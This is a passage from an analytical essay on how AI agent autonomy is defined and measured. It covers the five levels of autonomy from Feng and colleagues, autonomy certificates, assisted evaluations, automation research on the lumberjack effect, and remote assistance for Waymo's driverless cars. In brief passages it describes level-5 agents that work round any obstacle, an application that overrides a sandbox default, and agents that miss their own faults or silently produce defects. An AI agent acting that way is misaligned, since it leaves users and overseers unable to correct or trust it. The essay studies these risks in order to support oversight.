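Suchman is more careful, asking researchers to describe the differences *within* a configuration, as her photocopier study does. The users could see the copier and each other, while the adviser could detect only changes in the copier's state. That difference affected their interaction throughout. It was partly a fact about the adviser, which an engineer could have changed by giving it a camera.

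## Autonomy as a choice made by an agent's developer

The researchers who built the photocopier's adviser chose what it could detect. The developer of a language-model agent similarly chooses when the agent stops for its user and what the user can do then. Feng and colleagues base five levels of autonomy on these choices. They define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which it is designed to operate without involving a user. The user is whoever made the original request, human or AI. Their account falls between the two sides of the dispute because it gives each agent a level, as the system-property view would, but the level describes how the developer intends the agent and a user to work together.

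### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five levels. A user wants to understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. At every level, the agent uses the same model and the same computer, which it shares with the user. It also has the same tools for operating programs, browsing the web, running code and writing documents.

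| Level and user's role | How the research gets done | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | The user plans the work, searches and reads. The agent suggests search terms, summarises reports on request and helps to complete code. | Direct everything; the agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves |
| 2, collaborator | The agent drafts a plan, which the user edits. The agent then summarises reports while the user analyses data. | Change the agent's work, or take it over at any time |
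| 3, consultant | The agent plans and does most of the work. It asks which topics to explore further and checks its references with the user. | Comment, pause the agent and request changes, but not take over |
| 4, approver | The agent picks its own sources and data. It stops when it needs a password, and before writing up it asks the user to confirm the format. | Specify beforehand which actions need approval, then approve or refuse them |
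| 5, observer | The agent does everything, and finds a way round any obstacle. | Read the activity log, or switch the agent off |

Levels 3 and 4 differ the least. A level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from the report, whereas a level 4 agent proposes a bullet-pointed summary and waits for a yes or no. The name "approver" is also a little misleading, because the programmer who plans her own work and approves every edit is an operator. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. The small firm's weekend agent is at level 4 if its design makes it hold doubtful invoices until Monday, and at level 5 if nothing makes it wait.

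A higher level isn't necessarily better in this scheme. Level 1 suits expert work in which mistakes have serious consequences, and people who want to learn a skill by practising it. Level 4 suits jobs with many small decisions. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may usually outweigh its benefits, except in a sealed environment or where a person's involvement would make the result worse.

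### What the developer can choose

Feng and colleagues call the level of autonomy a design decision, separate from the agent's capability and its environment. This is true in one sense, because the developer in their example can choose any of the five levels without changing the model, the tools or the computer. But a change to one of those may still change the level, just as a driver can choose her speed on any road but has more speeds to choose from on a motorway than on a farm track.

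*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, argues that more capable models "unlock" new ways of working with AI, but that people still choose among them. Someone taking a driving test, for example, should use an ordinary car even if fully self-driving cars are available. The paper lists six options: no AI, and AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert or agent. (These names describe the AI's role, not the user's, which is why "consultant" comes below "collaborator" here and above it in the other scheme.)

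The developer is often not the only one who chooses an agent's level of autonomy. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, applied the five levels to 30 commercial agents and found that most covered a range. A single chat product could be at level 1 in ordinary conversation and somewhere from level 3 to 5 when doing "deep research". Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. With HubSpot's Breeze, a business customer sets up an agent at levels 1 to 3, but the finished agent can run at level 5 when a change in a database triggers it. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but the customer can turn this off. Staufer and colleagues call such an agent a joint product of the platform and the business.

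These ranges support the dependence claim, because a product's level varied with its mode and settings. However, they are evidence only about design, because the researchers relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test how the agents behaved.

### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could issue an *autonomy certificate* stating the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. The issuer could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a non-profit such as METR, or a company.

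The developer would submit a working agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument that the agent behaves at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. Autonomy cases are modeled on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The issuer would run private tests to check the argument, then either grant the certificate or ask for a revised agent or case. Other developers and agents could read the certificate in the agent's metadata.

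Certificates could help in building teams of agents. A team of only level 1 agents would wait for instructions that never came, and a team of only level 5 agents might communicate too little for anyone to steer it. Certificates could also improve safety frameworks, which often ask whether an agent can do something dangerous alone, such as earn its own money. A level 4 agent that can't do this alone may be nearly as risky as a level 5 agent that can, if all it lacks is one click of approval.

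Changing the agent's tools or environment would void the certificate, because either change can affect when the agent involves its user. Suppose the small firm's agent has a level 4 certificate because it asks before every payment, and the firm then lets it edit the database of suppliers' bank details. A wrong edit could send the next approved payment to a thief, and the issuer never tested whether the agent asks before editing. The developer would have to apply again, though Feng and colleagues expect recertification to be faster for minor updates.

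This rule is sensible, but it means the certificate covers a particular combination of model, tools and environment, which is closer to a deployment than to a model. The certificate still does not cover what the actual user does.

### Testing with a helper

Most benchmarks record only whether an agent completes a task by itself. To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an *assisted evaluation*, in which a user stands by to help. The user can be a person or another AI agent, and keeps a record of the help given. The test runs as follows:

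1. The tester chooses a set of tasks and a pass mark, T.
2. The agent attempts the tasks with no help. If it reaches T, it is at level 5.
3. If it falls short, it tries again with a user who can approve or reject its actions, as at level 4.
4. Each further round adds the help typical of the next level down, until the agent reaches T.
5. The tester uses the record of that help to assign a level.

Write s(ℓ) for the agent's score with the help typical of level ℓ. The result, M, is the highest level at which the agent still passes:

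M = max{ℓ : s(ℓ) ≥ T}.

Reaching level 1 this way takes five rounds. To save money, the tester can start at the level the agent seems to have, then give it less help if it passes and more if it fails.

In this example with invented numbers, a tester gives the firm's agent 100 routine invoices and 100 disputed ones and counts how many it handles correctly. The table includes rounds that a real tester would skip once the agent had passed.

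| Help from the user | Level | Routine invoices | Disputed invoices |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|
| None | 5 | 93 | 58 |
| Approves or rejects | 4 | 94 | 66 |
| Also gives advice | 3 | 96 | 81 |
| Also does part of the work | 2 | 98 | 92 |
| Plans and directs all of it | 1 | 99 | 97 |

The tester can change the agent's level by changing the pass mark, even though the agent and its permissions stay the same. With a pass mark of 90, the agent is at level 5 for routine invoices and level 2 for disputed ones. If the tester raises the pass mark to 95, the agent drops to level 3 for routine invoices and level 1 for disputed ones. With a pass mark of 80, it is at level 3 for disputed invoices.

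A better model would also change the result. If it handled 91 disputed invoices alone, the agent would move from level 2 to level 5 at the original pass mark, even if nobody redesigned how it works with its user. A better helper might change the result too, since an accountant's advice could help the agent more than a clerk's.

This is awkward for a framework that treats autonomy as independent of capability. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that capability and environment influence autonomy, but they want the test to measure autonomy "alongside, but distinctly from, capabilities". M measures how much the agent can do with a given amount of help, so it isn't distinct from capability.

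### Permission and competence

The framework makes more sense if the certificate and the test describe different quantities. The certificate is supposed to state P, the highest level of autonomy the developer permits, which is a matter of self-directedness. The other quantity, M, is the highest level at which the agent is good enough for a particular job, which is a matter of self-sufficiency. A cautious developer sets P below M, while setting P above M is the over-trust error.

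The assisted evaluation can't establish P. In the example, it rates the agent at level 2 for disputed invoices because the agent needs a lot of help with them. But if nothing in its design makes it stop, the agent will work through a pile of disputed invoices over the weekend and get 42 out of 100 wrong. A certificate based on the evaluation would give the firm a false assurance that the agent never operates above level 2.

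The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose the developer makes the agent wait for approval before each payment. In the first round, nobody is there to approve payments, so the agent would stall on the first routine invoice and fail. It would pass in the second round and get level 4, although it needs no help with the invoices themselves.

Feng and colleagues partly avoid this problem by saying that a test should measure the involvement an agent *requests*. But the help an agent requests matches the help it needs only if the agent can recognise when to ask, and agents often lack that ability. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes agents that sent emails, ran commands and managed files on their own, but couldn't reliably tell when a task was beyond them. The paper puts them at only level 2 on Mirsky's scale of 0 to 5, because level 3 requires an agent to notice its limits and hand over control.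 On Feng and colleagues' scale, an agent designed never to hand over control would be at level 5.

Several schemes measure only one of the two quantities. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex class of task that an agent completes alone at a chosen success rate, which is close to M. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of agents for chemistry, suggests dividing the number of points at which a person must approve by the number of consequential decisions, which is closer to P. An agent that needs approval for 3 of 12 consequential decisions would score 0.25, regardless of how well it does chemistry.

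In *Separating Capability from Permission*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) at the oil company ExxonMobil separately rate each system's capability, from C1 to C5, and its allowed autonomy, from A1 to A5. Capability sets an upper limit on the allowed level, and reviewers then choose a level at which the risk is acceptable. If even A1 is too risky, the system needs a redesign.

One of the company's systems finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan a whole repair from a general instruction, which makes it C4. The company runs it at A3, where a person approves consequential actions, because a bad repair could corrupt other data. Another system answers engineers' questions about oil wells. It is capable enough for A3, but the company limits it to giving advice (A2), partly because installing the wrong equipment down a well is irreversible.

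The separation is useful, but a general capability level is a poor upper limit on autonomy. A household thermostat can't plan or reason, so it would presumably be C1, and the limits would let it act only when somebody calls on it. Yet it runs safely all winter because its task is easy. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may have more freedom within a narrow scope. That is a reason to measure capability on the actual job, as an assisted evaluation does.

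A single autonomy level also doesn't show how quickly an agent improves with help. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) instead plots the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most k human interventions per task. The curve runs from k = 0, where the agent has no help, to unlimited k, where a person is always available. In this study, a person intervenes by approving actions that a security policy would otherwise block, so the curve depends on the policy as well as the agent's skill.

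Neither P nor M describes what happens once the agent is in use, when people may approve everything as a formality. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) asks that a claim of human approval be supported by evidence such as how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject a proposal. It also recommends inserting wrong proposals, with the resulting actions blocked, to see whether reviewers catch them.

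### What an inspector can read in the code

Reavis (2026), in *Leveling Up Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argues that a limit on an agent is real only if software enforces it. A rule that an agent may change only test systems means little if the agent also has the password to the live ones. Reavis heads the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. His six-level proposal includes agents that act freely within set boundaries, such as approving expenses up to $1,000. He leaves open how an auditor would verify a claimed level.

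In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) examined ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for connecting language models to tools and to each other. Three researchers read each application's code, without running it, and scored the application as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. The last column shows how closely their scores agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

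| Attribute | Lower autonomy | Higher autonomy | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Actions | Conversation only | Can run any code | 0.30 |
| Environment | Limited internet access, memory and computing power | Access to the internet and the host computer | 0.60 |
| Orchestration | Fixed sequence of steps | No limit on exchanges between agents | 0.67 |
| Human in the loop | Always consults the user | Never consults the user | 0.65 |
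| Observability | Dashboards or explanations for the user | No logs | 0.47 |

Developers can set some of these attributes with one line of code. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values: always, only when the agent is about to finish, and never. Seven of the ten applications got the "higher" score on this attribute. Developers mostly kept AutoGen's default settings, so whoever writes the defaults has considerable influence over how much oversight agents get. One application, Composio, consistently overrode a default that confines the agent's code to a sealed container.

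Code inspection is cheap and can't cause the accidents that a live test might. It is also one of the few methods that measures P directly, since an approval step appears in the code however well the agent performs. But the researchers disagreed most about actions, partly because developers can add custom tools that are hard to trace. An application can also consult a person at the start and then run many sub-agents that never do. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that seeks approval after every mouse click is less autonomous than one that seeks it only after trying several searches, and conclude that the answer may depend on what the person is approving.

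Feng and colleagues accept code inspection only as a preliminary check, because the code doesn't show whether the user understands what she approves or how the agent adapts to her replies. The code also can't show how often the model will ask for help when the harness doesn't require it.

### Profiles instead of a single level

Two agents can have the same level of autonomy and differ enormously in the harm they could do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore give each agent a profile, which scores autonomy and their other three components of agency out of 5. ("Efficacy" is their word for causal impact.)

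| | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| AlphaGo, a program that plays Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo's driverless car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both score 3 for autonomy, but AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go. The efficacy score reflects this difference by combining the agent's influence with its surroundings, which may be simulated, physical, or reachable only through people. Slight influence over the physical world scores 3, the same as moderate influence through people. AlphaGo's autonomy score also depends partly on its surroundings, because people have to start and end its games and make sure it follows tournament rules.

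In *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, Safin and Balta (2026) combine the five user roles with five levels of agency. At the lowest level of agency, an agent only reasons about text it is given. At level 4 it can make changes that are easy to reverse, and at level 5 it can make ones that are hard to undo, such as payments. Safin and Balta argue that developers can't set autonomy and agency independently in practice. With more autonomy, people have fewer chances to correct mistakes, so the agent should have only the powers it can use reliably alone. An agent that reads new laws all day and posts summaries can run at high autonomy, because it can't alter any official record.

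The firm's weekend agent is high on both scales, the combination that Safin and Balta consider hardest to deploy. The firm could add a *checkpoint*, a fixed pause before every payment, but nothing would get paid until Monday. It could rely on *escalation*, in which the agent stops when it is unsure, but that fails if the agent doesn't recognise a forged invoice as doubtful. Or it could reduce the agent's agency without reducing its autonomy, by letting it pay trusted suppliers up to a small limit and prepare all other payments as drafts. The agent could then work unsupervised all weekend, and a large forged invoice would still be unpaid when somebody read it on Monday.

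## Whether the level of automation predicts how people perform

When a firm lets an agent pay its invoices, someone still has to step in when the agent makes a mistake. Since about 1990, psychologists have run experiments on whether the degree of automation predicts how well people handle such mistakes, and how well the work goes the rest of the time. This is the oldest empirical test of the scales. If a scale passed, designers could use it to estimate how people were likely to perform, whether or not autonomy is a property of the machine.

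### The lumberjack effect

The usual prediction is that with more automation, routine work goes better and takes less effort, but people do worse when the automation fails than they would have done with less of it. The psychologist Christopher Wickens, who helped devise the four-stage model of automation, named this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, gives the example of software that helps surgeons find their way inside the body. ("DOA" is degree of automation.) The more such software does, the faster and more accurately a surgeon should work while it is reliable, and the more harm its errors should cause.

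The supposed reason is a loss of *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what the system is doing and what is likely to happen next. A pilot who has let the autopilot control the altitude for an hour may not know the plane's altitude.

Whether the bargain is worth it depends on how often failures happen. Suppose extra automation saves b minutes on each routine task and costs c extra minutes on each failure, and a share q of tasks fail. The automation saves time overall if

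(1 − q) b > q c.

If a coding agent saves a programmer 10 minutes on each task it completes successfully and fails badly once in 1,000 tasks, it saves time overall unless a failure wastes more than 9,990 minutes, or about 166 hours. According to the lumberjack effect, both the time saved by a success and the time lost to a failure grow as the degree of automation rises.

### Eighteen experiments

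In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. They found 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions within each experiment, starting with manual work at 0. A condition ranked higher if it automated the same stage to a higher level, automated a later stage, or both.

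As with the three hospitals' insulin pumps, a high level of automation at an early stage can't be ranked against a low level at a later one. None of the 18 experiments compared the two, so the results don't show which would leave people worse off if the automation failed.

The researchers also ranked the conditions by their results. Too few of the experiments had reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used only the statistically significant differences and treated the rest as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which compares conditions two at a time and runs from +1, when more automation always goes with a higher score, to −1, when it always goes with a lower one. Suppose high automation significantly beats both medium automation and manual work, which tie with each other. Two of the three pairs then fit the prediction and one is a tie, and with the usual correction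 for ties

τ = 2 / √(3 × 2) ≈ 0.82.

These are the averages across experiments:

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average tau | p |
|---|:---:|---:|---:|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
| Manual performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

All four averages are in the predicted direction, although the one for workload isn't significant. (The published p-value for workload also looks too low. The test statistic printed with it implies about .11.)

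The result for routine work is strong. The other three are weaker than they look because the tests were one-tailed, meaning they counted only effects in the predicted direction. Only the result for routine work would be significant on the more common two-tailed test. The experiments also had mixed results for situation awareness, which fell with more automation in five of them, didn't change in four and rose in two.

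Tau measures how consistently the conditions fall in a certain order, not how far apart they are. So even if tau for performance after a breakdown were a perfect −1, a designer couldn't use it to work out a value for c.

### Who chooses the action

The meta-analysis also found that the trade-off becomes worse when automation goes from analysing information to selecting an action, for example from predicting a patient's blood sugar to picking the drip rate. In the six experiments that compared systems across this boundary, the average tau was .68 for routine performance and −.90 for performance after a breakdown.

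One explanation is that people who choose actions themselves keep track of the situation, so they are better prepared to take over. The researchers therefore advised designers to keep people involved in decisions wherever a failure would be serious. They rejected the simpler advice that a medium level of automation is best, because each step up seemed to add some risk.

The advice is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and the −.90 combines their taus of −.82 and −1. The same three researchers ran both experiments, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

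### A test in a nuclear control room

The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. Greg Jamieson, an engineer in Toronto, and Gyrd Skraaning, a researcher at Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, doubted that the results would apply to professionals doing complicated jobs. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020, first published online in 2019), they tested the prediction with licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. The data came from a 2002 experiment that was not designed to test the lumberjack effect.

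Eight crews of three worked through operating procedures by hand and with three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. Each scenario began with a routine test of the plant's pressure relief valves. One valve stuck open. Later the plant developed another fault, such as a leak, and then the reactor shut down automatically. Both events brought the relief system back into use, and the crew had to close a separate valve to stop the plant from losing coolant.

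The lumberjack prediction was that crews with more automation would handle the stuck valve worse. Jamieson and Skraaning found no significant difference in workload or in how fast or how well crews handled the valve. Situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what was predicted.

The crews' own opinions were less encouraging. With more automation, they reported more trouble staying involved and poorer cooperation with the system.

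### Whether the test was fair

Wickens and colleagues replied that the experiment had not properly tested the effect. Their main objection was that a valve had failed, while the procedure system helping the crew worked correctly throughout. A more capable assistant might well help people deal with a broken valve, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the assistant itself breaks down or gives bad advice.

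This objection is only partly right. The procedure system could not continue past the stuck valve, so from the crew's point of view the help did stop. Even Mica Endsley, who supports the lumberjack effect, later accepted that the fault was representative of many real automation failures. But the experiment did not include a different kind of failure, in which the system recommends the wrong step without signalling any uncertainty.

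Wickens and colleagues also pointed out that the experiment didn't measure routine performance. The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails, so an experiment that measures only one can't show that the trade-off is absent. Jamieson and Skraaning had measured both in a companion experiment, which they presented earlier in a talk. In Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, automated procedures made routine work more efficient in a French simulator, with no effect on failure performance, awareness or workload. But the participants were mostly engineers, not licensed operators, and they worked alone.

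Eight crews may also be too few to reveal a real difference. Jamieson and Skraaning responded in *The Harder They Fall?* (2020) by adding data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. They calculated that the larger data set had a 94 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed (a statistical power of 0.94). The degree of automation still had no significant effect on response time (p = .78) or task performance (p = .70). This is their best reply, and it makes a large effect in that control room unlikely.

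The finding about situation awareness is harder to defend. After each scenario, the operators rated how important different plant readings had been, and the researchers scored these ratings by how well they agreed with experts. Wickens and colleagues objected that someone can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Jamieson and Skraaning replied that nobody has properly validated a measure of awareness for such plants, and that stopping a realistic scenario to question operators disrupts their work. Both points are reasonable, but neither shows that the operators knew the state of the plant when they needed to.

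### The exchange of 2024

The argument resumed when Skraaning and Jamieson published *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which attributes some of the confusion to the word "failure". Most experiments use a sudden, unexplained loss of function, but accidents are often more complicated. Before Turkish Airlines Flight 1951 crashed in 2009, an altimeter gave a false reading and the automatic throttle responded to it as designed. Defining failure as a breakdown of the automation itself would exclude this crash, but counting every surprise as a failure would make the category too broad to test.

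In an invited commentary, Endsley defended the lumberjack effect. She cited a review of 26 aircraft accidents and incidents that involved automation. By her count, 58 per cent included a loss of awareness or a pilot who was "out of the loop". The review shows that experienced pilots do lose track of what automation is doing, but establishing that the risk rises with the degree of automation would require a comparison with similar flights that used less automation.

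Endsley also argued that the effect is probabilistic, so a few experiments that fail to find it don't refute it. She wrote that more automation can even improve awareness by freeing people's attention, until other tasks take it up. She thought the control-room crews had no competing tasks and would hardly have been surprised by another stuck valve after the first. Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews were dealing with several developing problems at once, and that some never found the solution. They insisted that the lumberjack model predicts a general effect of more automation, and said that if the effect appears only under certain conditions, the model's supporters should add those conditions to it.

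That demand seems fair. A model in which awareness can rise or fall depending on what else people are doing may well be true, but then its predictions no longer depend mainly on the level of automation.

The two sides also interpret the other studies of realistic work differently. Jamieson and Skraaning had listed six, including their own two. More automation improved routine performance in two of the six and worsened it in one. None showed lower awareness or worse performance after a failure, although not all had measured both. Endsley replied that some of these studies were very small, with six participants in one and three per condition in another. She also found that three of the studies Jamieson and Skraaning had offered as counterexamples had results in the direction of the lumberjack prediction, though these were not statistically significant.

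Newer work suggests that people using the same degree of automation may cope differently with its failure. *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025) reports a simulated air traffic control experiment in which participants had a highly automated aid and a simpler one that highlighted aircraft they might need to check. The results suggest that the highlighting, if it still works, can help people when the main aid fails. When both failed, people were worse at noticing the main aid's failure, apparently because they had relied on the highlighting to direct their attention.

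In controlled tasks, the degree of automation predicts routine performance fairly well and performance after a breakdown less reliably. Researchers still dispute whether the second prediction holds for trained professionals in complex workplaces. The evidence for it comes mostly from students, and much of the evidence against it comes from small studies that might have missed a real effect. The air traffic result also supports the dependence claim, since a description of the main aid alone would not have predicted how people coped.

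### From control rooms to language-model agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) comes close to applying the lumberjack effect to agents like the programmer's coding assistant and the small firm's weekend agent. It starts from what Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation, that the more a system can do, the less practised and informed its operator becomes, and the less able to step in when it matters. The paper argues from emerging evidence that the same is happening with AI agents, and that even experts are affected. For example, an experienced developer may over-rely on an agent when writing in an unfamiliar programming language.

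One reason to want separate evidence is that the old ranking depends on telling the stages of a task apart. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026) points out that a coding agent can read a request, choose an operation and run it while the user sees a single turn in a chat window. A harness can separate the stages again by showing a plan first and waiting for approval.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) argues that researchers established the lumberjack effect only in trained operators working in bounded domains, while anybody can now use generative AI for almost anything. It leaves open whether the effect will persist, grow or change. The contrast is a little overdrawn, because many of the "operators" were students who had practised only briefly. But they had at least practised the task by hand, while a person who asks an agent to write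 software may never have written any, and so cannot go back to doing it manually.

Agents also tend to fail differently from the automation in the experiments that measured a return to manual work. That automation broke down completely and participants had to take over, whereas an agent that writes faulty code usually keeps running without reporting a problem. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They were confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would reveal what was wrong. This resembles the poor performance after a failure that the lumberjack effect describes, but that effect concerns how performance changes with the degree of automation.

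*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) comes closer to making that comparison. In its experiment, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill, in a simulated environment. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. The researchers varied how much users took part in each phase, which roughly corresponds to varying the automation of the last two stages, selecting an action and carrying it out.

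Taking part in planning and execution helped users correct flawed plans and fix mistakes, so less automation could produce better results. It also took more mental effort and left users less confident in their decisions. These findings fit the older research reasonably well. But in some tasks the users' changes made the plan worse, and taking part did not teach them when to trust the agent. A plausible plan could still mislead them. This is a problem for the advice to keep people involved in choosing actions, because they can still approve the wrong one.

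The experiment didn't test the full lumberjack prediction, since nobody had to take over after a long period in which the agent had worked well. Agents have also improved a great deal since then. If they now make fewer mistakes, users have less to correct on an ordinary day and probably less reason to stay alert.

In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 real incidents into 12 types of failure and coded the level of autonomy at which each arose. All 12 types occurred at both low and high autonomy, though they took different forms. A user's options for dealing with a failure depended on how much the agent completed before involving her again. For example, an agent that makes payments all weekend and reports on Monday may leave her many mistakes to reverse, instead of the single mistake she would face if it paused after each payment.

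These records can't show whether failures become more likely or more serious as autonomy rises, because nobody knows how many tasks went well at each level. An experiment could test this by having programmers use the same model for several weeks, with some approving every edit, some approving only the plan and some seeing only the finished code. The researchers would then plant the same subtle fault in every project and measure how long each group took to find it and whether they could repair it without the agent.

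## What driverless cars show about hidden human support

A driverless taxi has no driver who might lose track of the road, but people elsewhere still help it. Waymo runs its cars at SAE Level 4, so within their service area they should need no person as a fallback. If that level describes the car alone, the cars should cope when the people helping them are busy, whereas if it describes the whole operation, problems elsewhere in the operation should cause trouble even for cars with nothing wrong on board.

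### Advice from a control room

Most operators of driverless vehicles rely on remote assistance, in which a person advises the car but doesn't drive it. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. A remote assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag, and tells the car to proceed.

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey asked seven American companies how they use remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise, and that a truck that gets no answer will do something safe, such as pull off the freeway. Waymo replied that when its software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a pool of assistants and keeps control of the car in the meantime. Waymo says the software usually resolves the question before anybody answers. Otherwise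 an assistant replies within seconds, perhaps by suggesting a path round an obstacle, and returns to the pool. The software can reject the suggestion or wait before following it, for example because a cyclist is about to cross the suggested path.

Tesla goes further and lets its staff remotely drive a stuck car at up to 10 miles an hour as a last resort. Waymo's nearest equivalent is a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour, which it had never used outside training. Tesla's remote driving doesn't automatically put its cars at Level 3, because the SAE standard gives an example of a Level 4 delivery vehicle that breaks down, parks itself and is then driven home remotely.

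All the companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice. But according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This happened because a person made a mistake and the software didn't catch it.

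### How often people help

The most specific figures on how often people help are old and come from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company. In 2023 its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote in an online comment that its cars were getting remote assistance 2 to 4 per cent of the time, Gizmodo reported. The company added that a session began roughly every four to five miles. Many of these sessions involved no human help, according to a fuller quotation from Vogt in Newsio's *Cruise confirms robotaxis rely on human assistance every four to five miles* (2023), because the car often opened a session before establishing that it needed help and resolved the problem before a person looked.

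Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) gives the number of its assistants but not how often they help. Cruise's staffing figure comes from The Truth About Cars' *Shocker*.

| | Cruise, 2023 | Waymo, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cars per assistant | 15 to 20 | About 43 (3,000 cars, 70 assistants on duty) |
| Distance between sessions | 4 to 5 miles | Not disclosed |
| Share of driving time in a session | 2 to 4% | Not disclosed |

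Human Progress, a website, argues that if 70 people can cover 3,000 cars, the system must be handling the vast majority of situations on its own. The ratio is good evidence against secret remote control, since 70 people can't steer 3,000 cars, but it still allows for a lot of help. Waymo's cars drive about 4 million miles a week, and 70 assistants on duty around the clock work a total of 11,760 hours a week, so each hour of an assistant's time covers about 340 miles. If an answer took half a minute, an assistant could give 120 an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles. The true rate is probably far lower, because assistants aren't busy every minute, but the staffing figure alone can't establish that.

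The number of remote operators can also depend more on the law than on what the car can do. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles.

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their staff intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. It said software improvements had "materially reduced" the number of requests per mile, but gave no figure for any date.

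### Maps, depots and permits

Remote assistants are a small part of the workforce. Waymo's letter also lists mechanics, electricians who maintain the chargers, people who prepare the cars for passengers, and professional drivers who test the technology. The most senior remote assistants also respond to collisions, talk to the police and arrange towing.

Waymo and Cruise first spent years sending human drivers round San Francisco to collect data and map the city, according to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who saw the cars every time he left his house there. The companies also needed permission to operate. Cruise (2022) wrote to California's utilities regulator asking to expand its driverless passenger service to speeds of up to 35 miles an hour and to all hours of the day, starting with 100 cars. Companies also limit where the cars go, and widen those limits in steps. *Waymo adds nearly 250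 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one such expansion, which took place within a week.

Some of this support is weak evidence about autonomy. An ordinary taxi also needs a garage, a mechanic and a licence, and that doesn't mean its driver can't drive. Support is better evidence when it replaces something the driver would have done. A taxi driver can usually work out for herself whether to cross a junction, and can move her car when a firefighter tells her to.

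### The power cut in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the cars sometimes sent a request to a human assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. In a filing to the utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars handled dark signals from about noon without notable trouble. At around 5 pm the requests began to far exceed their usual volume. Assistants took longer to answer, and some cars waited at junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm.

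The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. It seems to confuse stops with cars, since Waymo reported 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 pm, and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and the car drove on by itself after more than 96 per cent of all the stops. Staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the car in the other cases, 63 by the authority's count.

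Even so, some of the stops did harm. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents with driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A disabled Waymo car blocked an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Firefighters at the burning substation had to move another to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold.

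The delay at the junctions is easiest to understand as a queue:

assistants needed = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request.

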